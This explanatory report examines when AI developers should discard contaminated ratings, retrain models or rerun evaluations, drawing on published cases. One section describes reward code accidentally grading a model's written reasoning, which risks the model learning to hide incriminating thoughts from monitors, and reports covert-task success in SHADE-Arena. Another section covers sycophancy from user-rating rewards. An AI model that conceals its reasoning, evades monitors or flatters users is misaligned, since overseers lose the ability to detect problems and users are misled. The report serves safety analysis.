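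Min and colleagues tested influence functions on Anthropic's public preference data. In one training set of 15,000 pairs, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour *sycophantic* responses, which flatter or agree with the user regardless of the facts. Influence functions detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several standard outlier detection methods.

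In another test, on the original data with no errors added, people checked 100 of the pairs that the method had flagged and judged 47 to be mislabelled. That yield is useful for searching a large dataset, but the other 53 pairs were not judged to be wrong, so a flag is a better reason to have a pair rated again than to delete it.

The method is now fairly practical. Min and colleagues cut the stored record for each pair from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so 15,000 pairs take about 4 gigabytes instead of 2.4 terabytes.

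The method depends heavily on the choice of trusted ratings. To find length bias, the researchers used 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was both helpful and short. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective. After a leak of the chatbots' names, the trusted set should come from raters who never saw the names, and it should include many comparisons between A and other chatbots. If exposed raters supplied the trusted ratings, the method could flag honest votes against A as errors.

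This work also applies influence functions only to the reward model. They can help explain why the reward model gives higher scores to responses with em dashes, but not how much a language model trained against it has changed.

### Training on unreliable feedback

If a company continues a run with bad ratings, the remaining training may achieve very little. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested post-training with unreliable data in both stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), then learns from preference comparisons, in this case through DPO.

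In most of the experiments, a small language model supplied both the examples and the comparisons used to train a larger one. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions safely. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model did better than the small one, but much worse than when it was trained on correct examples. DPO on the small model's comparisons then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

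On the mathematics task, DPO with comparisons that always favoured the better answer did improve the model, even though its earlier training used unreliable examples. Replacing bad ratings with good ones can therefore be worthwhile even if a model's earlier training was poor.

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to its penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the model learned to exploit mistakes in the comparisons, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the model from changing enough to unlearn mistakes it had learned from the examples. With perfect comparisons, a weak penalty worked best.

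Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the comparisons to improve the example answers. It splits the examples in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers for the half it hasn't seen, so it can't repeat mistakes it has memorised. Raters compare the old and new answers, and the new answer replaces the old one where raters prefer it, for up to 15% of the examples per round. The method then trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the updated examples.

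This method did better than DPO in all four simulated settings and in a study with paid workers, who had one to two minutes to write each answer and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. Even unreliable comparisons helped, since performance fell when the researchers replaced answers without asking anyone to compare them.

Starting afresh in each round keeps a new model from inheriting the previous model's errors. But label refinement both restarts the model and uses the comparisons differently, so the experiment doesn't show how much a company would gain by removing contaminated ratings and restarting an ordinary DPO run.

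Label refinement also needs raters who choose the better answer more than half the time. Suppose the new answer is better in half of all cases, and the company replaces 150 answers in a round. If raters are right 70% of the time, 105 of the replacements are better than the originals and 45 are worse. If raters follow an outdated answer sheet and are right only 40% of the time, 60 are better and 90 are worse. The method therefore suits hurried raters better than raters who share a strong bias.

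Ye and colleagues did not test the conventional pipeline, which uses a separate reward model, and they acknowledge that their findings may not apply to it. The mistakes in their data also came from people hurrying under time limits, not from people who had seen an answer sheet.

### Skywork's retrained reward models

There seems to be no public case of a laboratory retraining a model because human raters had been exposed. Skywork did retrain two reward models, but because some prompts in its training data also appeared in RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. This is contamination in the usual AI sense of leaked test questions, which doesn't necessarily make any of the preference labels wrong.

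Lambert, who helped create the benchmark, disclosed the overlap in his note *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. He ran a script that searched for sequences of 7 to 13 words that appeared in both sets of prompts. Nearly 80% of the matching RewardBench prompts were about mathematics or programming. Most of the matching training prompts came from a dataset generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta may have trained that model on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced.

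Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the set, and retrained both reward models. The following scores are from its report and its page for the new models:

| Reward model | RewardBench score before | RewardBench score after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| 27 billion parameters | 93.8 | 94.3 |

The improvement puzzled Liu and colleagues, because removing leaked test questions should normally lower a score. They suggest that the removed pairs expressed different preferences from those RewardBench measures. Their later report, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), is consistent with this. It compares popular preference datasets across seven benchmarks, and the dataset that supplied the removed pairs averaged 55.5, while another from the same family averaged 67.0.

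The leak may also have given the reward model little advantage. Lambert's script compared only prompts, so a match doesn't mean that the model had learned which response RewardBench labels as better. The model was in much the same position as a rater who has seen a question but not the expected answer.

The gains of about half a point could also be ordinary variation between training runs, and they were uneven. The larger model gained 2.0 points on reasoning but lost 1.5 on difficult chat questions. The clean-up was also incomplete. It cut the matching prompts in the training data from 5,402 to 445, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match, down from 673. When Liu and colleagues removed the remaining matches and retrained again, the scores hardly changed, which is better evidence that those matches didn't matter.

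Retraining was the right response here because it took few resources and settled a question about a public ranking. It did not fix models that other developers had already trained on the first version of the data. RewardBench's maintainers added a warning flag to the leaderboard for models they knew had been trained on that version. A better benchmark score also doesn't show whether the new reward models would train better language models. *RewardBench 2*, the benchmark's successor, notes that progress on such tests has not brought an equal improvement in training.

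Outsiders could check Skywork's repair because the company had published the data. It did not publish the training data for its 2025 reward models, which made later suspicions much harder to resolve. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tested the models by removing an unnecessary formatting instruction from 154 benchmark questions, along with the matching part of the responses. Skywork's best model lost 13.6 points, and four of its other models lost between 4.6 and 5.9. Wang treats this as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark, but says the drop can't be explained with certainty without the training data.

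### Anthropic's exposed reward code

Anthropic's error with Claude Mythos Preview is the closest public parallel to an exposed rater, although the rater was software. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic tries to hide that reasoning from the *reward code* that scores the model's work during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and people who monitor the reasoning could then miss a warning sign.

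A technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved graphical interface use, office work, and a small set of science and technical tasks. In some cases the code included preference models, which do the same job as the reward models described here. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic kept the model in use and disclosed the error. It doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. It still judged the overall risk from the model acting against its developers' wishes to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

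Anthropic's case depends only partly on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its thinking. It relies on the weaker claim that Mythos Preview needs to write its reasoning down to solve hard problems, and would therefore struggle to carry out a complicated plan without leaving traces. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and its performance didn't suffer, which suggests that the original wording didn't contain a hidden code. Anthropic also monitored the model's behaviour during training and looked for misconduct in other tests.

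The results on secrecy are harder to interpret. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long written reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. The exposed reward code might have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also more capable. Opus 4.6 isn't a clean comparison because it had the same error. Repeating part of the training from an earlier checkpoint with the error fixed would give a better comparison.

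Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Its *System Card* (2026) gives the model's powerful cybersecurity skills as the main reason, and the restriction was not a response to this error. In the risk update, however, Anthropic acknowledges that its mistakes in developing the model reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research took a harsher view in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or "chain of thought", is the model's written reasoning). It points out that this was at least the second such accident. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that even this limited exposure may have affected behaviour, and that future models could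 inherit disguised reasoning if they learn from the affected models' transcripts.

Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of 100 is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. For an error affecting 0.01% of examples, the same inspection would have only a 1% chance of finding it, and the company would need to inspect about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance. An automatic test would work better for the rarer error. The company could change the reasoning, leave everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes.

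Redwood guesses that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours, and that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable process to prevent it. These are outsiders' estimates, but even several times that effort seems reasonable for a system used to train one leading model after another. Redwood also praises Anthropic for disclosing the error and accepts that Anthropic's safety case didn't depend heavily on the reasoning. It mainly calls for better processes, not for Anthropic to retrain the model.

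OpenAI has reported similar accidents. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the affected models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading the reasoning and said that GPT-5.5 was unaffected. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and changed it in response to the most important criticisms. Such outside review is especially valuable when a company decides to continue rather than redo the training run, because the company saves money if its own tests find nothing wrong.

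### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

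A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse what a model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 1.5. If user ratings have a weight of 10% and the main reward has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.78. At 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.80.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The users had not seen anything they shouldn't have, and many were presumably giving their honest opinion, so deleting a few people's ratings would not have solved the problem.

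The checks before launch missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of opinion. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because the previous version had worked acceptably for the public, so it didn't need to train a new one first. It could investigate the cause while people used the older model.

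## When must an evaluation be run again?

Repeating an evaluation usually costs much less than repeating a training run. The main drawback is that the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones, so a company should replace only the part that failed. If a few raters were exposed, it needs new raters, and if the questions have leaked, it needs new questions. If the procedure keeps exposing people, the company has to change the procedure, because new raters and new questions will soon have the same problem.

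### What to replace

| Fault | Example | Remedy | Comparison with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few exposed raters | Three of 30 raters saw an old answer sheet | Fresh raters for the affected items | Still fair if the fresh raters are equally strict |
| Leaked items | Someone posted the questions and expected answers online | New items | Unfair until some old models take the new test |
| A design that exposes people | The rating page shows file names that include the model's name | A new page, then new ratings | Unfair, because the old scores include the effect of the names |

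The wrong remedy can waste a whole round of ratings. Replacing the raters may not help if the answers are online, because the new raters may have read them too, and new questions won't fix a rating page that shows the models' names.

Fresh raters can change a score by being stricter than the old ones. If they pass 55% of chatbot A's answers and the old raters passed 60% of the same answers, A will seem to have got worse. To check for this, the company can mix in some responses that unexposed raters have already judged and see whether the fresh raters pass them at the same rate. Side-by-side comparisons are less sensitive to strictness, because a strict rater is usually strict with both responses.

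After a leak, the company may not have to write new questions straight away. If 60 of its 400 medical questions have leaked, it can drop them and recompute every older model's score on the other 340, provided it kept the results for each question. All the models are then scored on the same questions, and the margin of error grows by only about 8%. This works badly if the 60 include every question about drug interactions, because the shorter test would no longer cover that subject.

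A faulty design is the hardest to correct for, since every earlier score has the same flaw. The company can measure the flaw by randomly assigning raters to the old page or the new one and showing both groups the same responses. If chatbot A wins 58% of comparisons on the old page and 54% on the new one, the names probably added about 4 points to A's win rate. That figure may not apply to other chatbots, so the company shouldn't subtract 4 points from every old score.

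### New version numbers and old models

A test with new questions needs a new version number, or people will compare scores that came from different tests. Suppose model X scored 70% on version 1 and a newer model, Y, scores 74% on version 2. If the company then runs X on version 2 and it scores 76%, the new questions are easier and Y is 2 points behind X.

It is better to rerun several old models, especially after a leak:

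| Model | Released | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Before the leak | 70% | 66% |
| Q | Before the leak | 62% | 58% |
| R | After the leak | 75% | 62% |

P and Q each lost 4 points, so version 2 is probably a little harder. R lost 13, and the extra 9 points may be an advantage it had gained by training on the leaked questions. With 400 questions in each version, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is about 8 points, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If the company had rerun only R, it would have concluded that the new test was much harder than it is. The new questions make the test fair again, but undoing R's training on the old ones would take retraining of the kind Skywork did.

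This works only if the company keeps access to its old models. Once a developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can run it on version 2 and compare the result with its version 1 score.

An evaluator who changes only the scoring formula can recompute every model's score without asking anyone to vote again, as long as the original votes were kept. Arena, the public leaderboard, first scored models with Elo, a rating system from chess, and later switched to Bradley–Terry. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they switched because Bradley–Terry gives better statistical estimates.

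### Arena's anonymity rule

Arena counts only anonymous votes and applies this rule to each vote separately. The site reveals the models' names as soon as a visitor votes, so any later vote on the same answers doesn't affect the leaderboard. In the 2024 version of the site, Chiang and colleagues also dropped conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, including those in which a chatbot identified itself.

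Evaluations rarely need to be restarted under this rule, because an inadmissible vote never enters the ranking. The rule doesn't favour either model, since it depends on what the visitor could see and not on which model she chose. A small drawback is that the keyword filter also removes harmless conversations, such as a question about how a particular AI company makes money.

Visitors write their own prompts, so Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak. Chiang and colleagues prefer a live test partly because the questions in a fixed one can become contaminated over time.

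The rule misses voters who recognise a model's style. They know as much as someone who can see the name, but the site has no record of it. The reveal may make this more common, because regular visitors find out after every vote which model wrote which answer. Clearing the leaderboard and starting again wouldn't help, since the same visitors would recognise the same styles. Arena could delay the reveal until the end of a visit, but finding out which model won is probably part of the fun, and fewer people might vote.

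The effect on the average is probably modest. If a third of voters recognised a model, its win rate would move by only 2 or 3 points, going by the authorship-label experiment. Arena can add features of the answers to its Bradley–Terry model, which it calls *style control*. This can correct for a general preference for certain kinds of answer, but it probably can't distinguish voters who like a style from voters who use it to identify their favourite brand.

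### How far poor votes can move a ranking

Two or three points can matter or not, depending on how close the models are. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how sensitive Arena's rankings are to poor votes. They took 55,000 public votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. They then checked the ranks of three models:

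| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places, one up and one down. Much of this movement was probably chance. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which should leave the order almost unchanged if there are enough votes. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which is hard to explain except by chance. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the 55,000 comparisons, while Arena had collected more than 2 million votes by October 2024. The same share of random votes should therefore change the full leaderboard less.

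Collecting more votes doesn't protect a ranking against votes that all favour one model. Zhao and colleagues also simulated such votes, and report that a model can move by up to five places when 10% of votes are poor, whether careless or deliberately biased. They assumed that Arena's filters for bots and unusual voting patterns would miss these votes, and they could not estimate how many real votes are poor.

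Arena's early results show why some rankings are much more fragile than others. By January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had won 68% of its 2,564 battles against an older version of GPT-4. Even if a tenth of those votes had come from people who always chose GPT-4 Turbo, it would still have won 64% of the rest. The older GPT-4 and Mistral Medium had split their 566 battles about evenly, so a few poor votes could have decided which ranked higher.

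A company should decide whether to rerun an evaluation based on the claim it wants to make. The claim "our model beats last year's" may still be supported despite a fault that makes "our model is ranked seventh" meaningless. An evaluator that publishes ranks should also publish the margins of error, so that readers can see which neighbouring models are effectively tied.

It is hard to clean up a ranking afterwards by removing voters who disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and as much time as they liked. Their agreement ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter based on agreement would have treated these careful students much like people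 who vote at random.

### METR's redesigned experiment

Published decisions to rerun or keep a study mostly concern people doing a task themselves rather than rating AI responses. One of the clearest examples comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, it had found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and later concluded that the design no longer worked.

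The second experiment had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held some tasks back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

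The developers' choices changed what the experiment measured, even though they weren't exposed to forbidden information. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is about 17%. If developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, the experiment will find a saving of 10%. Recruiting more developers would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

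METR published its results despite these problems. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much.

The changes METR is considering all involve compromises. It could give developers fixed tasks so they can't hold any back, but these would not be the tasks they choose in their ordinary work. It could run shorter experiments and perhaps raise the pay, which it cut from $150 an hour in the first study to $50 in the second. Or it could tell each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but METR expects more people would refuse to take part.

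The lower pay also weakens the comparison between METR's two studies. The returning developers help with that comparison, as rerunning old models on a new test would, because they show how the result changed among some of the same people. But there were only ten of them, and they had changed too, having gained several more months' experience with AI.

A rating project can have a similar fault if raters choose their own items. They may skip the long, technical responses, and the results will then cover only the easy ones, no matter how many raters the company hires. Assigning items at random and recording every refusal would at least show how large the problem is.

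### A biology trial with a few rule breakers

Some participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used AI when they weren't allowed to, but the breaches were too small to justify a restart. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 77 people could use AI models and the internet, while 76 had only the internet. The researchers blocked AI tools on the second group's devices and told them not to use any, but four admitted in an exit survey to occasionally using them.

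Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, and probably couldn't have. Even if all four had received the full benefit of AI, the difference between the groups would have shrunk by only about 5%. People often don't admit to using AI, so there may have been more users, but with 12 the difference would still have shrunk by only 16%.

The trial's greater weakness was that only four people with AI and five without it completed the main sequence of tasks. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this left the trial with too little statistical power. Running it again with the same tasks and the same number of people would probably leave the main question open, even if every participant followed the rules.

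For the main result, the researchers counted everyone they had randomly assigned, on the intention-to-treat principle. They also reported results for the 128 people who attended regularly. In one task, growing cells, the choice affected whether the benefit of AI was statistically significant:

| People counted | Success with AI | Success without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
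| Regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

A researcher who could choose after seeing both rows might be tempted to choose the second. Hong and colleagues fixed their main analysis before they learned who was in which group. A separate three-person committee, which didn't know either, decided who counted as a regular attender.

They also changed some of the rules during and after the trial. After it ended, they cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original because the materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They hadn't yet compared the groups, so they couldn't have known which group the change would help.

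### The breach at Mercor

A leak can also start at a contractor, and each client then has to work out which of its data is affected. Mercor, which hires experts for AI training work, confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some clients' datasets and details of their secret projects.

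Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, while OpenAI investigated but let its current projects continue, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, reported that a Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause and an investigation, and that Anthropic declined to comment. In July, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, under a headline saying that Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach.

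None of these articles mentions a client that discarded ratings or reran an evaluation. They are mainly about trade secrets and personal data, so the pause isn't evidence that Meta thought its ratings were contaminated.

Pausing is still a sensible first response to a leak of this kind. It stops new ratings from coming in while the client finds out which files the attackers took, and it doesn't commit the client to discarding anything. The next step depends on the files. Raters are meant to know the labelling instructions, so a leak of those wouldn't contaminate their work, though it might help a competitor. If test questions leaked with their expected answers, the client would have reason to replace the questions before using them again. In either case, the breach wouldn't affect ratings submitted before it.

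### Restarting only after a disappointing result

A restart can bias a result even if the second run is flawless. Suppose chatbots A and B are equally good, and each run of a test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring A better. A's developer accepts a win but reruns the test after any other result. The chance that it eventually gets a win is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$$

The false-positive rate has almost doubled, to 9.75%. It would be 14.3% with up to three tries and 22.6% with up to five.

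The same habit is more dangerous in safety tests. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that reruns the test after a failure raises that chance to 36%.

A developer may have a good reason for every rerun and still bias the result. Suppose half of all runs contain a fault serious enough to justify a restart, but the developer looks for faults only when A fails to win. Its false-positive rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 7.4%. If it checked every run with equal care and restarted every faulty one, whatever the result, the rate would stay at 5%. So the developer should look for exposed raters as thoroughly after a win as after a loss.

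Deciding whether to rerun an evaluation is much easier with a restart rule written in advance. Ideally, the rule doesn't use the scores. The company could compare the largest error that exposure could plausibly cause with the smallest lead it cares about. In the earlier example with a fifth of the ratings exposed, that error was 3 points, so a company that cares only about leads of 5 points or more could keep the run. With two-fifths exposed, the possible error would be 6 points, and the company should run the affected part again.

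The rule should also say that the new result replaces the old one, whatever it shows. If the company wants two chances for some other reason, it can require stronger evidence from each by testing at 2.5% instead of 5%, which keeps the combined false-positive rate just under 5%.

As with discarding ratings, someone who hasn't seen the results should decide what to do about faults that the rule doesn't cover. In a small team, everybody may already know how the test went, in which case someone outside the team should decide, as Hong and colleagues' committee did on attendance. The team must not tell that person that the result was surprising, since that reveals much about the results.

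Sometimes a strange score leads someone to find a fault. If A wins 95% of its comparisons one afternoon, somebody will look at the rating page and notice that it shows the models' names. The company shouldn't ignore the fault just because a strange score led to its discovery, but it should then check its other evaluations for the same fault, including those whose results it liked.

The company should publish the abandoned run along with the new one. Readers who know there were two runs can allow for the higher false-positive rate and judge whether the reason for the restart was convincing. Other researchers may also learn from the data. METR released the dataset from its troubled experiment, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used METR's results to explore how much the missing tasks and developers might matter. It estimated a 20% speedup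 under assumptions that deliberately leaned towards large benefits, but doesn't present this as a best guess. If a company can't release its data because the questions are still in use, it can at least publish both scores, the number of exposed raters and the reason it started again.
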